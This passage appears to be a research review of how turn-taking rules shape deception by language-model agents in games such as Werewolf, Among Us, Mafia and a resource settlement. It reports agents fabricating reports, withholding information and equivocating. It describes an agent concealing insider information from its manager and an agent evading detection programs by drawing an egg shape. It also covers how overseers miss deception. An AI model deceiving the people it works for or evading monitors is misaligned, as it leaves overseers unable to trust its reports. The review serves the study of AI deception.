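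The competitive agents planned much more than the aligned agents and said much less. They spent 71% of their actions gathering supplies, against 56% for aligned agents, and made deposits about half as often. When they planned to deceive, they nearly always planned to withhold. The competitive agent in the mixed games also said little, sending 2.54 messages per game while the two aligned agents sent between nine and ten each. Its seat may partly explain this, because the agent in the same seat of the all-competitive games was also the quietest, with 3.02 messages per game.

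The last column of the table shows the study's main result. Across the three groups, 61% to 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, which presents the same study, Shi, Zhang and colleagues conclude that planned deception "migrates from false commitments to selective withholding" when silence is an option. Some of these rounds did contain messages, since an agent could also withhold information by sending a true but incomplete report.

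### Why the denominator matters

Aligned agents deceived 1.3 times as often as competitive ones per message (28.65% against 21.65%), but 2.9 times as often per opportunity (23.25% against 7.95%). The two ratios differ because the aligned agents sent more messages. In 2,000 agent-rounds, they sent 1,724 messages, about 465 of them deceptive. The competitive agents sent only 830 in the same number of agent-rounds, about 159 of them deceptive.

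The two rates are linked by how much the agents talk:

per-opportunity rate = per-message rate × checkable messages per opportunity

Aligned agents were somewhat more likely to deceive in any given message and sent about twice as many messages. Multiplied together, these two differences account for nearly all of the 2.9. (An opportunity here is one agent-round, although an agent could send both a public and a private message in it.)

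The per-message rate is useful to someone who has just received a report, because it gives the chance that the report is deceptive. The per-opportunity rate is better for someone running the whole system, who may care more about how many deceptive messages an agent will send over a day's work.

Neither rate counts silent withholding. Suppose an agent sees a drought coming and deliberately says nothing. Its per-message rate stays the same, because there is no message to count. Its per-opportunity rate falls, because the silent round adds to the denominator but not the numerator, so an agent looks more honest by that measure the more it hides by staying silent.

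Adding the premeditated and impulsive rounds gives a count that includes planned silence. By this count, competitive agents deceived in 30.80% of agent-rounds, aligned agents in 24.85% and mixed groups in 22.35%. Competitive agents have the highest rate here, although their per-opportunity rate was by far the lowest. They planned deception but sent no deceptive message in about 23% of their agent-rounds, compared with about 3% for aligned agents.

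An overseer that reads only the agents' messages or only their plans will miss most of one group's deception, because the aligned agents' inventions appear only in their messages and the competitive agents' silence shows up only in their plans. Shi recommends checking the two against each other, which requires access to the plans.

### More deception in private

The agents deceived more in private messages than in public ones. The private and public rates were 40.3% and 24.9% among aligned agents, 27.9% and 18.6% in mixed groups, and 43.7% and 16.3% among competitive agents. Shi suggests that the models have learned from their training data to be more careful in public, where others can hold them to what they say.

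The samples are small. The competitive agents sent only 87 private messages in 50 games, so their 43.7% is 38 deceptive messages. The mixed groups sent 111 and the aligned agents 231. Chance is still unlikely to explain the gap among competitive agents, unless a few unusual games produced most of the messages. The gap in the mixed groups is much less certain. The private messages may also have covered different topics, since the agents chose what to send through each channel.

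### When silence is deceptive

An agent is using silence to keep up a false belief only if it knows something relevant to what the others are doing, and the others believe, or are about to conclude, something false that a message would correct. The agent must also be staying silent to leave them with that false belief, not because it forgot or had nothing to add.

Whether silence deceives also depends on what the others expect. If the scouts have agreed to report every danger, they will take a quiet round to mean that there is none, and an agent that conceals a drought has misled them as surely as if it had written that all was well. Without such an expectation, they can infer little from silence. The agent has withheld information, but it may not have deceived anyone.

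Shi treats both cases alike. In one example of premeditated silence, a competitive agent planned to take the last food in its region, keep its "detailed resource timing private" and not confirm its next move or its inventory. It then sent no message. An agent can keep its inventory private without misleading anybody, just as a business that doesn't disclose its stock levels usually isn't deceiving its competitors, though this agent's silence may have left the others with a false belief.

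The judge could not tell these cases apart because it was given only the plan and the message labels, not the agent's observations, so it could not check whether the agent knew anything worth reporting. The 24.65% for competitive agents is best read as a rate of planned secrecy, much of which may not have been deceptive. The rules for messages, however, were lenient about partial reports. An agent that announced that it had found water but left out an approaching drought counted as truthful.

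*Age of LLM* (2026) shows how ambiguous a missing message can be. In this two-player strategy game, each player can attach one message to its moves. When players attacked, they announced it in 22% of turns, sent a placid message in 33% and sent no message in 9%. The researchers warn that a player who sent no message may have just forgotten, because the prompt asks for a message but does not require one. Even deliberate silence would not mislead an opponent much, since an opponent in a war game has little reason to expect a warning. A message about peaceful development, sent while building a missile silo, is more clearly deceptive.

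Withholding is easier to score when researchers know exactly what each agent could have revealed. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents in experimental markets receive private signals and can comment in public. A model then compares each comment with the agent's signal and classifies it as revealing the signal, avoiding disclosure or stating the opposite. The study found no robust evidence that telling agents to be strategic changed how they communicated. The measure does not settle whether withholding was deceptive, since a trader may have no duty to share what it knows.

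A direct question creates a much stronger expectation. In one case from *When Agents Collude* (2026), an agent running Llama 3.1 8B trades on inside information about a merger and then reports to its manager, who asks whether it knew about the merger in advance. In its private reasoning, the agent plans to avoid the subject, and its answer attributes the trade solely to public market data. The researchers classify this as concealment by omission because the agent never denies having the tip. But the word "solely" makes the answer false. Once the agent had to explain itself, it could not easily leave out the tip without misstating its reasons.

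### How far the comparison goes

The evidence suggests but does not establish that the freedom to stay silent led agents to withhold information instead of lying, because the promise games and the settlement differ in much more than the duty to speak. The promise games spell out the payoff of every combination of actions, whereas the settlement's agents have only a one-sentence goal and a few rules. The wording also differs, since the promise games have stages for a plan, an announcement and an action, while the settlement has phases for communicating and acting. Shi names all three differences and says that the experiments cannot isolate which one matters. A controlled experiment would keep the same task and change only whether agents may send nothing.

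Deception also means different things in the two settings. In the promise games, an agent deceives by not doing what it announced, while in the settlement it deceives by misreporting what it saw. The published rules for checking messages cover only reports, not whether the agents kept their promises to one another.

Even the premeditation figures are closer than they look, because the 96% in the Diner's Dilemma and the 24.65% among competitive agents are both shares of all agent-rounds, including honest ones. Of the rounds with deception, 80% involved premeditation among competitive agents, 45% in mixed groups and 19% among aligned agents. The competitive agents planned most of their deception, much as the agents in many of the promise games did. The two groups therefore differ most clearly in the form their deception took.

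The settlement's prompt may also have encouraged secrecy. Although Shi says the prompt never mentions deception, honesty or strategy, it tells agents to consider "what's in your interest to share or keep private" and asks for a plan "including what you will/won't share". An agent that writes this plan will often name something it won't share, and if it then sends nothing, the judge can mark the round as premeditated. The plans are also self-reports, so they may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

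Even the aligned agents had a slight conflict of interest. Every agent is told in its instructions that, if the settlement survives, the program will rank them by personal gold. This ranking gave the aligned agents a small incentive to misrepresent things, although Shi argues that they had none.

The rules count some true reports as fabrications. If one agent finds gold in the mines and tells another, and the second repeats it without having been there, the rules mark the second agent's report as a fabrication. Shi argues that the agent is presenting second-hand information as its own observation, and the message format does ask for "what you observed". But a listener who believes the report will be right about the mines. Aligned agents send more messages and so have more to repeat, which may raise their fabrication rate more than it raises the rate for competitive agents.

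Repeated truths can't explain all the fabrications, because 15.3% of the aligned agents' messages were fabrications in the opening round, when those agents had received nothing to repeat. Repetition might explain part of the later rise. By the last round, the share of fabrications had risen from 15.3% to 31.8% among aligned agents, from 5.0% to 35.7% in mixed groups, and from 8.3% to 41.3% among competitive agents. Shi links the increase to dwindling supplies, but acknowledges that threats also became more common and the end of the game drew closer.

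Fabrication also varied with an agent's seat. In the aligned games, the first two agents deceived in 18% and 23% of their messages, and the last two in 38% and 39%. Shi suspects that position or turn order contributes, but the agents also started in different regions. The third began in an empty region and the fourth in one that held only gold, so the difference in rates is not good evidence about speaking order.

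The scoring was unstable. An appendix gives different deception scores for what appear to be the same games, since the survival rates and message volumes are identical. In the appendix, competitive agents premeditated in 42.35% of rounds instead of 24.65%, and deceived in 17.51% of messages instead of 21.65%. The most likely explanation is an earlier version of the scoring method. In both versions, aligned agents deceive most per message and competitive agents premeditate most often, so these comparisons are more reliable than the exact percentages.

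The main results come from a single model, which Shi considers the most important gap to fill. Results for GPT-5.4-mini in the same appendix are a little reassuring. Its agents sent 0.80 messages per round when aligned and 0.21 when competitive, while their premeditated rounds rose from 5.14% to 47.71%. But all the models Shi tested in the settlement come from OpenAI, and none of them were used in the repeated promise games.

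### Having to speak in Among Us

The promise games require agents to name an action, while other tests require them to speak but let them choose what to say. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Maria Milkowski and Tim Weninger had agents running Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of Among Us. Most players are crewmates who complete tasks around a map, and the rest are impostors who try to kill them without getting caught.

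The agents had to speak in the meetings where survivors decided whom to eject. The program prompted every survivor in each of three rounds of discussion. It logged an abstention if the model returned no text, but speaking was the only action it offered.

Milkowski and Weninger used another model, Gemini, to sort deceptive statements into three types. Falsification means stating something false, concealment means leaving out relevant facts, and equivocation means being vague or noncommittal in a misleading way. Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The remaining 6.0% were missing or impossible to classify.

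Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training penalizes outright falsehoods but does little to discourage evasive answers. The duty to speak is another possible explanation, compatible with theirs. An impostor that would rather say nothing still has to fill its turn, and a vague remark is the closest it can get to silence. Agents in the promise games could not be vague, because every announcement had to name an action. Together with the settlement, these cases suggest that an agent with the same wish to hide something may make a false commitment, make a vague remark or send no message at all, depending on what the protocol allows.

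That remains a hypothesis, because the studies used different models and tasks. Llama 3.2 is also weak by current standards, and its vagueness may have had little to do with hiding anything. About 98% of statements in the meetings were directives, such as proposals to check a particular room, and crewmates used them even more than impostors did. Gemini's labels matched those of human coders reasonably well, agreeing on 86% of a sample of 50 statements, but a listener can easily mistake empty talk for evasion.

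Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more statements of every type. No type of deception predicted which side won.

The 0.7% figure for concealment covers only omissions within statements, so it is a poor measure of how often the agents hid what they knew. Impostors could not stay silent and let the crewmates accuse one another.

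## Letting agents choose when to speak

Some tests, unlike the Among Us games, let agents choose when to speak, as people do in a meeting or a group chat. Agents may bid for the next turn, or share a live chat and repeatedly decide whether to post. Either way, a deceptive agent can hold back an accusation until it will do the most damage, or answer one before anyone else comments. Free timing also makes the results harder to interpret, because an agent may speak late, or not at all, for reasons unrelated to deception.

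### Bidding for the next turn

In Bailis and colleagues' version of Werewolf, each turn of the daytime debate has three steps:

1. Every player reads the debate so far and bids from 0 to 4. A 2, for example, stands for something critical and specific to say, and a 3 for an absolutely urgent wish to speak.
2. The program gives the turn to the highest bidder. It breaks ties at random, with better odds for players whom the last speaker mentioned.
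3. The winner writes a message, and everyone bids again until the debate reaches eight turns.

A player can bid 4 every time without penalty. Most players bid 0 at first, and more of them ask to speak as the debate goes on. Players whom the last speaker just mentioned bid 4 about 40% of the time throughout the debate.

Letting agents bid for the next turn gives an accused liar a good chance of replying immediately. In one game, the Seer exposed a Werewolf, and both Werewolves bid 4 while the rest of the village bid 0 or 2, so one of the Werewolves was certain to speak next. In a round-robin order, the next speaker could easily have been a villager who believed the Seer.

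Replying quickly may matter a lot. Bailis and colleagues held a non-binding vote after every message and found that a majority for exiling one player usually formed between the second and fifth messages, so a defence in the eighth turn would often come too late.

Speaking more often may make deceptive agents easier to catch, but the evidence is limited. When GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro played ten games against each other, GPT-4's two Werewolves together spoke 3.13 times per round and Gemini's 1.75 times. Gemini did especially well as the village, and Bailis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's Werewolves gave it more material to judge them by. But GPT-4's messages were also longer and more formal, which other players found suspicious, and ten games are too few to separate these explanations. GPT-4 also spoke more as the village (6.25 times against 4.86), but this isn't separate evidence that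 it is more talkative. The two models were always on opposite sides and shared eight turns per round, so when Gemini's Werewolves spoke less, GPT-4's villagers had more turns.

Bailis and colleagues also looked at when Seers chose to reveal what they knew. GPT-4 and GPT-4o waited longer than the other models, and the village exiled the Werewolf they named in 66.7% and 90.9% of cases, respectively, which the researchers attribute to the timing. However, the older Gemini Pro nearly always revealed its findings in the opening round and still succeeded in 75% of cases, so persuasiveness may matter more than waiting.

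Agarwal and colleagues adapted the bidding for their own Werewolf test, WOLF. Players bid from 0 to 10, and a higher bid improves their chance of speaking early. Players who often bid too high lose influence over later turns, so agents have a reason to save high bids for moments that matter, such as answering an accusation.

All 100 games used bidding, so the test can't show how bidding affects lying. The size of the dataset is also unclear. The count is 7,320 statements in the abstract and 324 in the results section, while an average of 32.4 per game over 100 games would make 3,240. Still, other players' suspicion of the Seer averaged 57.2% before it revealed its findings and 48.5% afterwards, which suggests that an honest player who waits for the right moment to speak can look like a liar in the meantime.

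### A scheduler in a live chat

Bidding still produces one message at a time, and nothing happens while the winner writes. In Eckhaus and colleagues' live Mafia chat, by contrast, people can keep posting while the agent runs through the following loop:

1. A scheduler, which is a language model with its own prompt, reads the chat with its timestamps and answers either "wait" or "send".
2. If the answer is "send", a second call to the model, the generator, writes one short message.
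3. The program waits one second for every word in the message, to imitate typing, and then posts it.

The scheduler's prompt depends on the agent's share of the messages so far. With n active players, an equal share is 1/n. The prompt encourages the agent to be as talkative as the others if it is below that share, or to let the others have their turn if it is above. Both parts ran on Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that was small even at the time.

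Eckhaus and colleagues ran 21 games with 64 people. Each game had 7 to 12 players, including one AI agent. The people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. The games produced 2,558 messages, 211 of them from the agent. The agent averaged 4.28 messages per daytime phase and people averaged 4.54. The gaps between its own messages and between other players' messages and its own were distributed much like people's but varied slightly less.

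The similar number of messages is unsurprising, because the prompt pushes the agent towards an equal share. This also partly explains the similar gaps between its own messages. The time from another player's message to the agent's next one is better evidence of human-like timing, since the prompt sets no target for it.

After each game, the people guessed which player was the agent, and 59.6% were right. With an average of 7.86 players per game, someone choosing at random among the others would be right about 15% of the time, so people did roughly four times better than chance. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that people struggled to detect the agent.

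The agent's timing probably didn't give it away. After learning which player was the agent, people rated its timing at 3.19 out of 5, higher than the relevance of its messages (2.99) or its similarity to a human (2.63). Its messages averaged 10.67 words, while people's averaged 4.19, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly from the text. In the first half-minute of one game, the agent said twice that it was still thinking things over, and another player pointed out that the game had only just started.

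The long messages also made the agent slower. At one second per word, an average message appeared about 11 seconds after the agent had written it, in a discussion that could last only two minutes. By then the agent might be answering a point the others had already dropped.

The agent won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as an ordinary player. But if the program assigned roles at random, the agent would have been mafia in only about five of the 21 games, too few to say much about how well it deceives. Eckhaus and colleagues showed that a small model can time its messages roughly as people do. They did not count lies or run the same agent with fixed turns, so we can't tell from their experiment whether choosing when to speak makes the agent more or less deceptive.

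### Talking too much or too little

In the same games, the group disproportionately voted out the players who had sent the most messages that day. Talking a lot may attract suspicion, but players may also talk more because they are already under suspicion, as with the late Werewolf statements in Mittal's games.

How much people talk can help reveal their hidden roles. In *Are You a Werewolf?*, Gokul Chittaranjan and Hayley Hung (2010) recorded about three hours of people playing Werewolf face to face. They used only non-verbal features of the audio, including how long each player spoke and how players interrupted one another. Their best classifier for detecting deceptive roles achieved a relative improvement of 87% over the baseline. Turn-taking patterns also helped predict the outcome of early rounds, when the groups were still large.

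In a round-robin test, every agent sends one message per round and nobody can interrupt, so message length is the only one of these signs left. Fixed turns may therefore make a deceptive agent harder to detect than in a free conversation, at least if agents reveal themselves the way people do.

There is only weak evidence that an agent's goal affects how often it chooses to speak. *Even More Deception* tested this with the bidding system from Bailis and colleagues. In each game, one agent either kept its normal goal, cared only about its own survival, or secretly worked for the other side. The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of four models, four roles and these three goals. How often the agent spoke did not vary consistently with its goal, and the differences that did appear depended on the model and the role.

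The content of the messages changed more clearly. Seers with their normal goal revealed their role or findings in 53% of their messages, while Seers whose only goal was survival did so in 37%. These Seers kept talking but left out information, whereas the competitive agents in Shi's settlement withheld it mostly by sending fewer messages.

The difference may come from the vote, since nobody could expel a quiet scout from the settlement. Werewolf players regularly challenge those who say little. In its private reasoning, one Werewolf notes that an accuser "put me on the spot by calling out my silence" and decides to join in, casting doubt on the players leading the discussion. Letting agents stay silent may have little effect if other players punish silence.

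### Scoring thoughts before speaking

A bid or a scheduler's "send" comes before the agent has decided what to say. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, reverse this order. Their system, Adversarial Inner Thoughts, first produces possible contributions and then asks whether any of them is worth posting. It adapts an earlier framework for cooperative conversation, called Inner Thoughts, to Werewolf, where saying something true and relevant can still be a mistake. It works in five steps:

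1. **Trigger.** A new message, or ten seconds of silence, starts the process.
2. **Retrieval.** The program finds the three stored memories or earlier thoughts that are most relevant to the latest message.
3. **Thought formation.** The model writes one quick reaction and three more considered thoughts. Each is a plan for a message, such as falsely claiming to be the Seer.
4. **Evaluation.** The model gives each thought a score from 1 to 5. It considers whether the thought fits the conversation, whether this is the right moment, whether it would help the agent's team, and whether it might expose a secret or contradict an earlier statement.
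5. **Participation.** The model judges whose turn it is. If someone has addressed the agent, it always speaks. If the floor is open, it speaks when its best considered thought scores at least 4.0. If the others are waiting for a different player to reply, the thought needs at least 4.3.

The higher threshold is for what Tanaka and colleagues call interrupting. Here that means posting before the player the group expects to answer, since nobody's message is cut off in a text chat. When no considered thought scores high enough, the agent sometimes posts its quick reaction to prevent too much silence.

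This design is useful for research on deception because it records what the agent considered but did not say. If a Werewolf thinks of a relevant fact and scores it low because it would expose a teammate, the log contains direct evidence of withholding. A bid of 0, by contrast, could mean that the agent was hiding something or that it had nothing to add. Tanaka and colleagues did not analyse their logs this way, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

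They evaluated the system on 60 five-player games in Japanese. All the agents in a game used the same version of the system. In 30 games this was the full version, running on GPT-5.6 Luna. In the other 30 it was a simpler baseline that also judged whose turn it was but did not score thoughts. The baseline always replied when addressed, stayed silent when someone else was addressed, and spoke 30% of the time when the floor was open.

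Ten people each watched six games replayed at their original speed, three with the full system and three with the baseline. They rated the dialogue on six scales from 1 to 7. The full system averaged higher on all six, including 3.9 against 3.3 for the timing of speech and silence, but no difference was statistically significant. Engagement came closest to significance (5.0 against 4.3, p = 0.121). When asked which they preferred, four raters chose the baseline, three chose the full system and three had no preference.

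With only ten raters, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. As Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge, a significant result would also have been hard to interpret, because the full system changes both what agents say and when they say it. Several raters praised the system's arguments but not its timing. The raters judged conversation quality, so their ratings don't show whether the system made agents more deceptive.

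### When a slow reply looks like evasion

Raters complained most often that players in the full system left direct questions unanswered. One wrote that many players "did not respond to questions from others", even when an answer could have cleared them of suspicion. The system has no option to ignore a question, although unanswered questions look like evasion in a game about hidden roles. Once the system recognizes that someone has addressed an agent, that agent always speaks.

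Tanaka and colleagues think the cause was computing time. The full system makes five calls to a language model each time something triggers it, while the baseline makes two. By the time an answer is ready, the other players may have moved on. The model may also have failed to detect that a question was meant for the agent. The evaluation included only games that finished within eight minutes, so if delays made games longer, the raters did not see the games with the worst delays.

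An excerpt from one game shows how misleading the transcript can be. A Werewolf called George and two Villagers, Shion and Mio, are the last three players. Mei had accused George before the group voted Mei out. Shion asks George why it thinks Mei was lying and whom it will vote for. In the next message, George ignores the question and asks Mio to justify her trust in Mei.

Agarwal and colleagues use the label "misdirection" for messages that draw attention away from the relevant facts. A judge who read only the text would probably apply it to George's message, with good reason, since George is the Werewolf. But Shion's question appeared only 0.2 seconds before that message. George had prepared the message in response to an earlier silence and had not read the question. George may still have been trying to weaken Mei's accusation, but was not trying to avoid Shion's question.

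This kind of error would affect slower agents more. A model that reasons for longer, or runs on slower hardware, will leave more questions unanswered and post more messages that seem to miss the point. If researchers ranked models by how often they evade questions in a live chat, the ranking would partly reflect speed. People may also read a slow answer as a sign of lying, so the delay could change how they vote. To separate delay from evasion, researchers need to log when each message arrived and which messages the agent had read when it began its reply. Fixed turns largely avoid the problem because the program waits for each agent to finish.

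Agents can make the same mistake about one another. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a sabotage game in the AI Village, a public project in which language models work side by side. Twelve agents, each with its own computer, internet access and persistent memory, shared a group chat and built a video game together. Every morning each agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs had to slip references to eggs into the video game without the others noticing. The agents could hold up to four meetings a day to vote out a suspect.

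On the first day, technical problems kept GPT-5 quiet, and the other agents became wary of it. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was so sure of GPT-5's guilt that it claimed to find the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's scripts. Every other agent agreed and voted GPT-5 out. GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but it apologized anyway.

This was one informal run with random roles, and nobody repeated it with fixed turns, so it can't show how much the open schedule contributed. The most successful deception also had little to do with conversation. The agents had written programs that searched new code for egg-related words, and Claude Opus 4.6 got past them by drawing an egg shape. But a fault did cause a silence that other agents treated as evidence of deception. In a round-robin game, they could at least have recognized the missing message as a missed turn.

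### Ideas lost while waiting

Schedules that make agents wait also have a drawback. People who brainstorm aloud in a group come up with fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987) traced much of the loss to waiting for a turn, which they called production blocking.

In the most direct of their experiments, people sat in separate rooms, and lights showed when another group member was talking. Those who had to wait for the others to finish produced roughly half as many ideas as those who could speak at any time. This happened even when they couldn't hear the others, so neither distraction nor borrowed ideas can explain it. While people wait, they may forget an idea, or concentrate on remembering it instead of having new ones.

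The program usually shows language models the whole conversation again at every turn, so they don't forget in quite this way. But an agent can lose a thought it never wrote down, and a point can become irrelevant before the agent gets to make it. Tanaka and colleagues' system may reduce the loss, because it keeps unspoken thoughts and can bring them back when a similar message appears. Nobody seems to have measured production blocking in deception tests with language models.

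Letting agents bid for turns could still distort the results. Suppose a Villager in Bailis and colleagues' game notices a contradiction and bids 2, but an accused Werewolf and its partner keep bidding 4. The debate ends after eight turns, before the Villager can mention the contradiction. In the transcript, this looks the same as withholding, and only the bids show that the Villager tried to speak. The Werewolves have also kept evidence from the group by taking up the turns, without saying anything false.

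### Two tracks in one competition

A direct comparison of the two timing rules would require playing the same game under both. AIWolfDial (2026), the international contest for Werewolf agents for which Tanaka and colleagues built theirs, comes close because it has two tracks. In the turn-based track, the server prompts each surviving agent to speak once per turn, in random order. In the anytime track, agents receive messages as soon as others post them and can speak whenever they like during a ten-minute discussion, up to four times a day.

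Both tracks include the same five-player village, with two Villagers, a Seer, a Werewolf and the Possessed, a human character with no special powers who sides with the Werewolf. The turn-based track also has a nine-player version. The organizers evaluate agents by win rate and by dialogue ratings from human judges and a language model, using criteria such as naturalness and consistency. Lies that suit an agent's role don't count against it, and the evaluation doesn't include how often agents lie.

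No published results appear to compare deception or win rates between the two tracks. AIWolfDial's announcement covers the rules and dates. Tanaka and colleagues compare two systems that both choose their own timing, so their experiment has no turn-based condition.

Even win rates would need to be compared with care, because the teams that enter one track may not enter the other. The four-message limit also affects how much agents say, not only when they say it. Tanaka and colleagues' agent keeps its last message of the day to announce its vote, which leaves three for everything else. An agent that has used up its messages can't answer an accusation, and its silence would again look like evasion.

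Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' Werewolf program could help, because it lets researchers switch the discussion format from speaking in sequence to speaking in parallel without changing the other rules. Their own comparison of rules used only round-robin discussion.

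## Time to prepare a lie

A turn-based test stops the conversation while an agent reasons. Suppose the suspect in the hypothetical game has to say where it was at midnight. It can go through everything the others have said, draft several alibis, drop those that conflict with the testimony and check the rest against its own earlier statements. The other agents see only the answer and can't tell whether it took one second or two minutes, so the suspect can prepare a consistent lie without a noticeable delay.

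In a live exchange, the other participants keep talking while an agent prepares a lie. A witness may come forward while a suspect is still working on an alibi, making it out of date before anyone reads it. The others can also see the delay and may take it for evasion, even when the cause is slow computing, as with Tanaka and colleagues' Werewolf agents. Most of what researchers know about these effects comes from studies of people.

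### How quickly people reply

People leave very short gaps between turns. In 2009, Tanya Stivers and colleagues measured how long speakers of ten languages took to answer yes-or-no questions in filmed everyday conversations. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, as *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports, and the averages for individual languages ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 milliseconds.

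These gaps are too short for a speaker to listen first and plan afterwards. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* reports that finding a word and preparing to say it takes 600 milliseconds or more, and that preparing a whole sentence takes well over a second. People therefore start planning their reply while the other person is still talking. A human liar can use that time too, but has to invent the lie while listening. A typical language-model agent receives the whole message before it starts to reason.

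A two-second pause stands out when replies normally come within a quarter of a second, but it isn't necessarily a sign of lying. Stivers and colleagues found that people confirm faster than they disconfirm, so an honest suspect who denies an accusation may well answer more slowly than one who admits it. Expectations also differ between communities. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 0.75 seconds between question and answer in a sample of 62 exchanges in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia. The method of measurement matters too. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* lists averages for English ranging from 236 to 480 milliseconds across different studies.

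### Prepared and unprepared lies

*Cues to Deception* by Bella DePaulo and colleagues (2003), the standard meta-analysis of how liars behave, covers 158 possible signs of lying. On average, across all the studies that measured reply delay, liars and truth-tellers took about equally long to begin their answers. But liars started about 0.2 standard deviations later than truth-tellers when people had no chance to plan, and about 0.1 standard deviations sooner when they could plan.

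Both effects are small. If the delays follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations means a randomly chosen liar is slower than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 56% of the time, so delay alone identifies liars only slightly better than chance. Preparation can also remove the delay entirely, which makes a quick answer poor evidence of honesty.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. They were right 54% of the time. They recognized 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. They were slightly less accurate with planned messages than with unplanned ones, by 0.14 standard deviations, and found the planned messages more truthful, by 0.13.

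If agents resembled people, giving them unlimited time to prepare in a test would therefore make their lies only a little more convincing. But people in these studies typically planned for minutes at most and had to remember their plans. An agent can check a draft against the full transcript at every turn, so it may gain more from the same preparation time.

### Adjusting a lie to the listener

Preparation matters less if a liar mostly improvises. David Buller and Judee Burgoon built their 1996 Interpersonal Deception Theory around that possibility. They treat deception as an exchange in which the liar adjusts to the listener's reactions, while the listener watches the liar and becomes more or less suspicious. EBSCO's *Interpersonal deception theory*, a short overview, adds that the effort can overload a liar, who may then unintentionally show signs of lying. Milkowski and Weninger took the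 categories of falsification, concealment and equivocation from this theory and applied them to their Among Us games.

Burgoon, Buller and colleagues' *Interpersonal Deception* reports one of the experiments behind the theory. The researchers paired people for interviews, half with friends and half with strangers. The interviewees either lied or told the truth, and the researchers made some interviewers moderately or highly suspicious beforehand. Interviewees noticed the suspicion, and interviewers noticed the deceit. The theory depends on the first finding, because liars can adapt only to suspicion they have noticed.

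Critics, including DePaulo, objected that the theory lists many things that may happen when people deceive each other but gives no mechanism to explain them. This makes it hard to refute, since a liar who becomes more fluent under questioning can be said to have adapted successfully, and one who becomes less fluent can be said to have been overloaded.

People tend to find a speaker more honest when somebody has asked the speaker probing questions. Buller and Burgoon's explanation is that the speaker senses the doubt and behaves more convincingly. Timothy Levine and Steven McCornack challenged this by holding the speaker's behaviour constant in recordings. They still found the effect, so at least part of it must come from the listeners. In a test with agents, a round of questions might likewise make a suspect look more honest to the voters, whatever it answered.

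The theory nevertheless draws attention to a property of the channel that agent tests also vary. *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?* treats interactivity as partly structural, meaning that it depends on features of the channel itself. Live chat and email are both written but differ in these features. Someone lying by email can spend an hour redrafting the message without the recipient knowing how long it took. In a live chat, the liar has to answer while the other person waits, but sees each reaction immediately and can adjust the lie.

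Delay also helps the reader, who can compare an email with earlier ones before replying, so the theory doesn't simply predict which channel favours the liar. The figures for planned messages suggest that a channel that allows preparation gives the liar a small advantage, but they don't isolate the effects of losing immediate feedback or of giving the reader more time.

A round-robin test combines two conditions that people rarely have together. The agent can take as long as it likes to prepare a message, as in email, and it sees the others' reactions before sending its next one, as in chat.

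### What a model's delay reflects

A person who hesitates may be struggling to suppress the truth. A language model's delay has a more mechanical explanation. For an agent that reasons before it answers, it is roughly

delay ≈ waiting time + (reasoning tokens + message tokens) / generation speed

Tokens are the chunks of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. Reasoning tokens are those it produces before its visible answer. Waiting time and generation speed depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the hardware is handling, so the same model can take two seconds to tell a lie in the morning and ten to tell the same lie in the afternoon.

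Only the number of tokens could reflect anything about the lie. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They gave three models 210 four-option multiple-choice questions and instructed the models to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone who speaks without regard for truth. They added the last role because such a speaker doesn't need to keep track of the truth, and they expected this role to produce the shortest reasoning.

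The table gives the average length of reasoning relative to the truth-teller's. Gemma sometimes skipped reasoning, and its ratios cover only the answers where it reasoned.

| Model | Liar | Indifferent to truth | Correct answers when indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 times | 2.1 times | 76.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.1 times | 4.0 times | 41.2% |

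All three models reasoned longer when lying than when telling the truth. Gemma also skipped reasoning less often when lying (5.8% of cases) than when telling the truth (28.4%). Some of the reasoning looks like the explanation for why lying takes people effort. For instance, GPT-OSS would identify the correct option, rule it out and then pick among the false ones.

Contrary to the prediction, the indifferent speaker reasoned as long as the liar or longer. In that role, GPT-OSS chose the correct answer about three quarters of the time but still wrote twice as much as the truth-teller. If it had reasoned only as long as the truth-teller before its true answers, it would have needed about five times as much reasoning before its false ones to produce that average. More likely, it needed extra reasoning to work out the unusual instruction. Morales and colleagues mention this explanation and also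 suggest that models trained to be honest may need extra reasoning to go against their training. They present token counts as a possible signal of lying, but not yet as a way to detect lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

To an observer who sees only the delay, a long pause may also just mean that the question was hard, since *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found across its datasets that models write more on harder questions. Two agents set to "high" reasoning effort may also think for very different lengths of time, because developers implement the setting differently. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), gpt-oss learned in training to follow effort keywords in its instructions, whereas the program running Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning.

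### Longer reasoning and honesty

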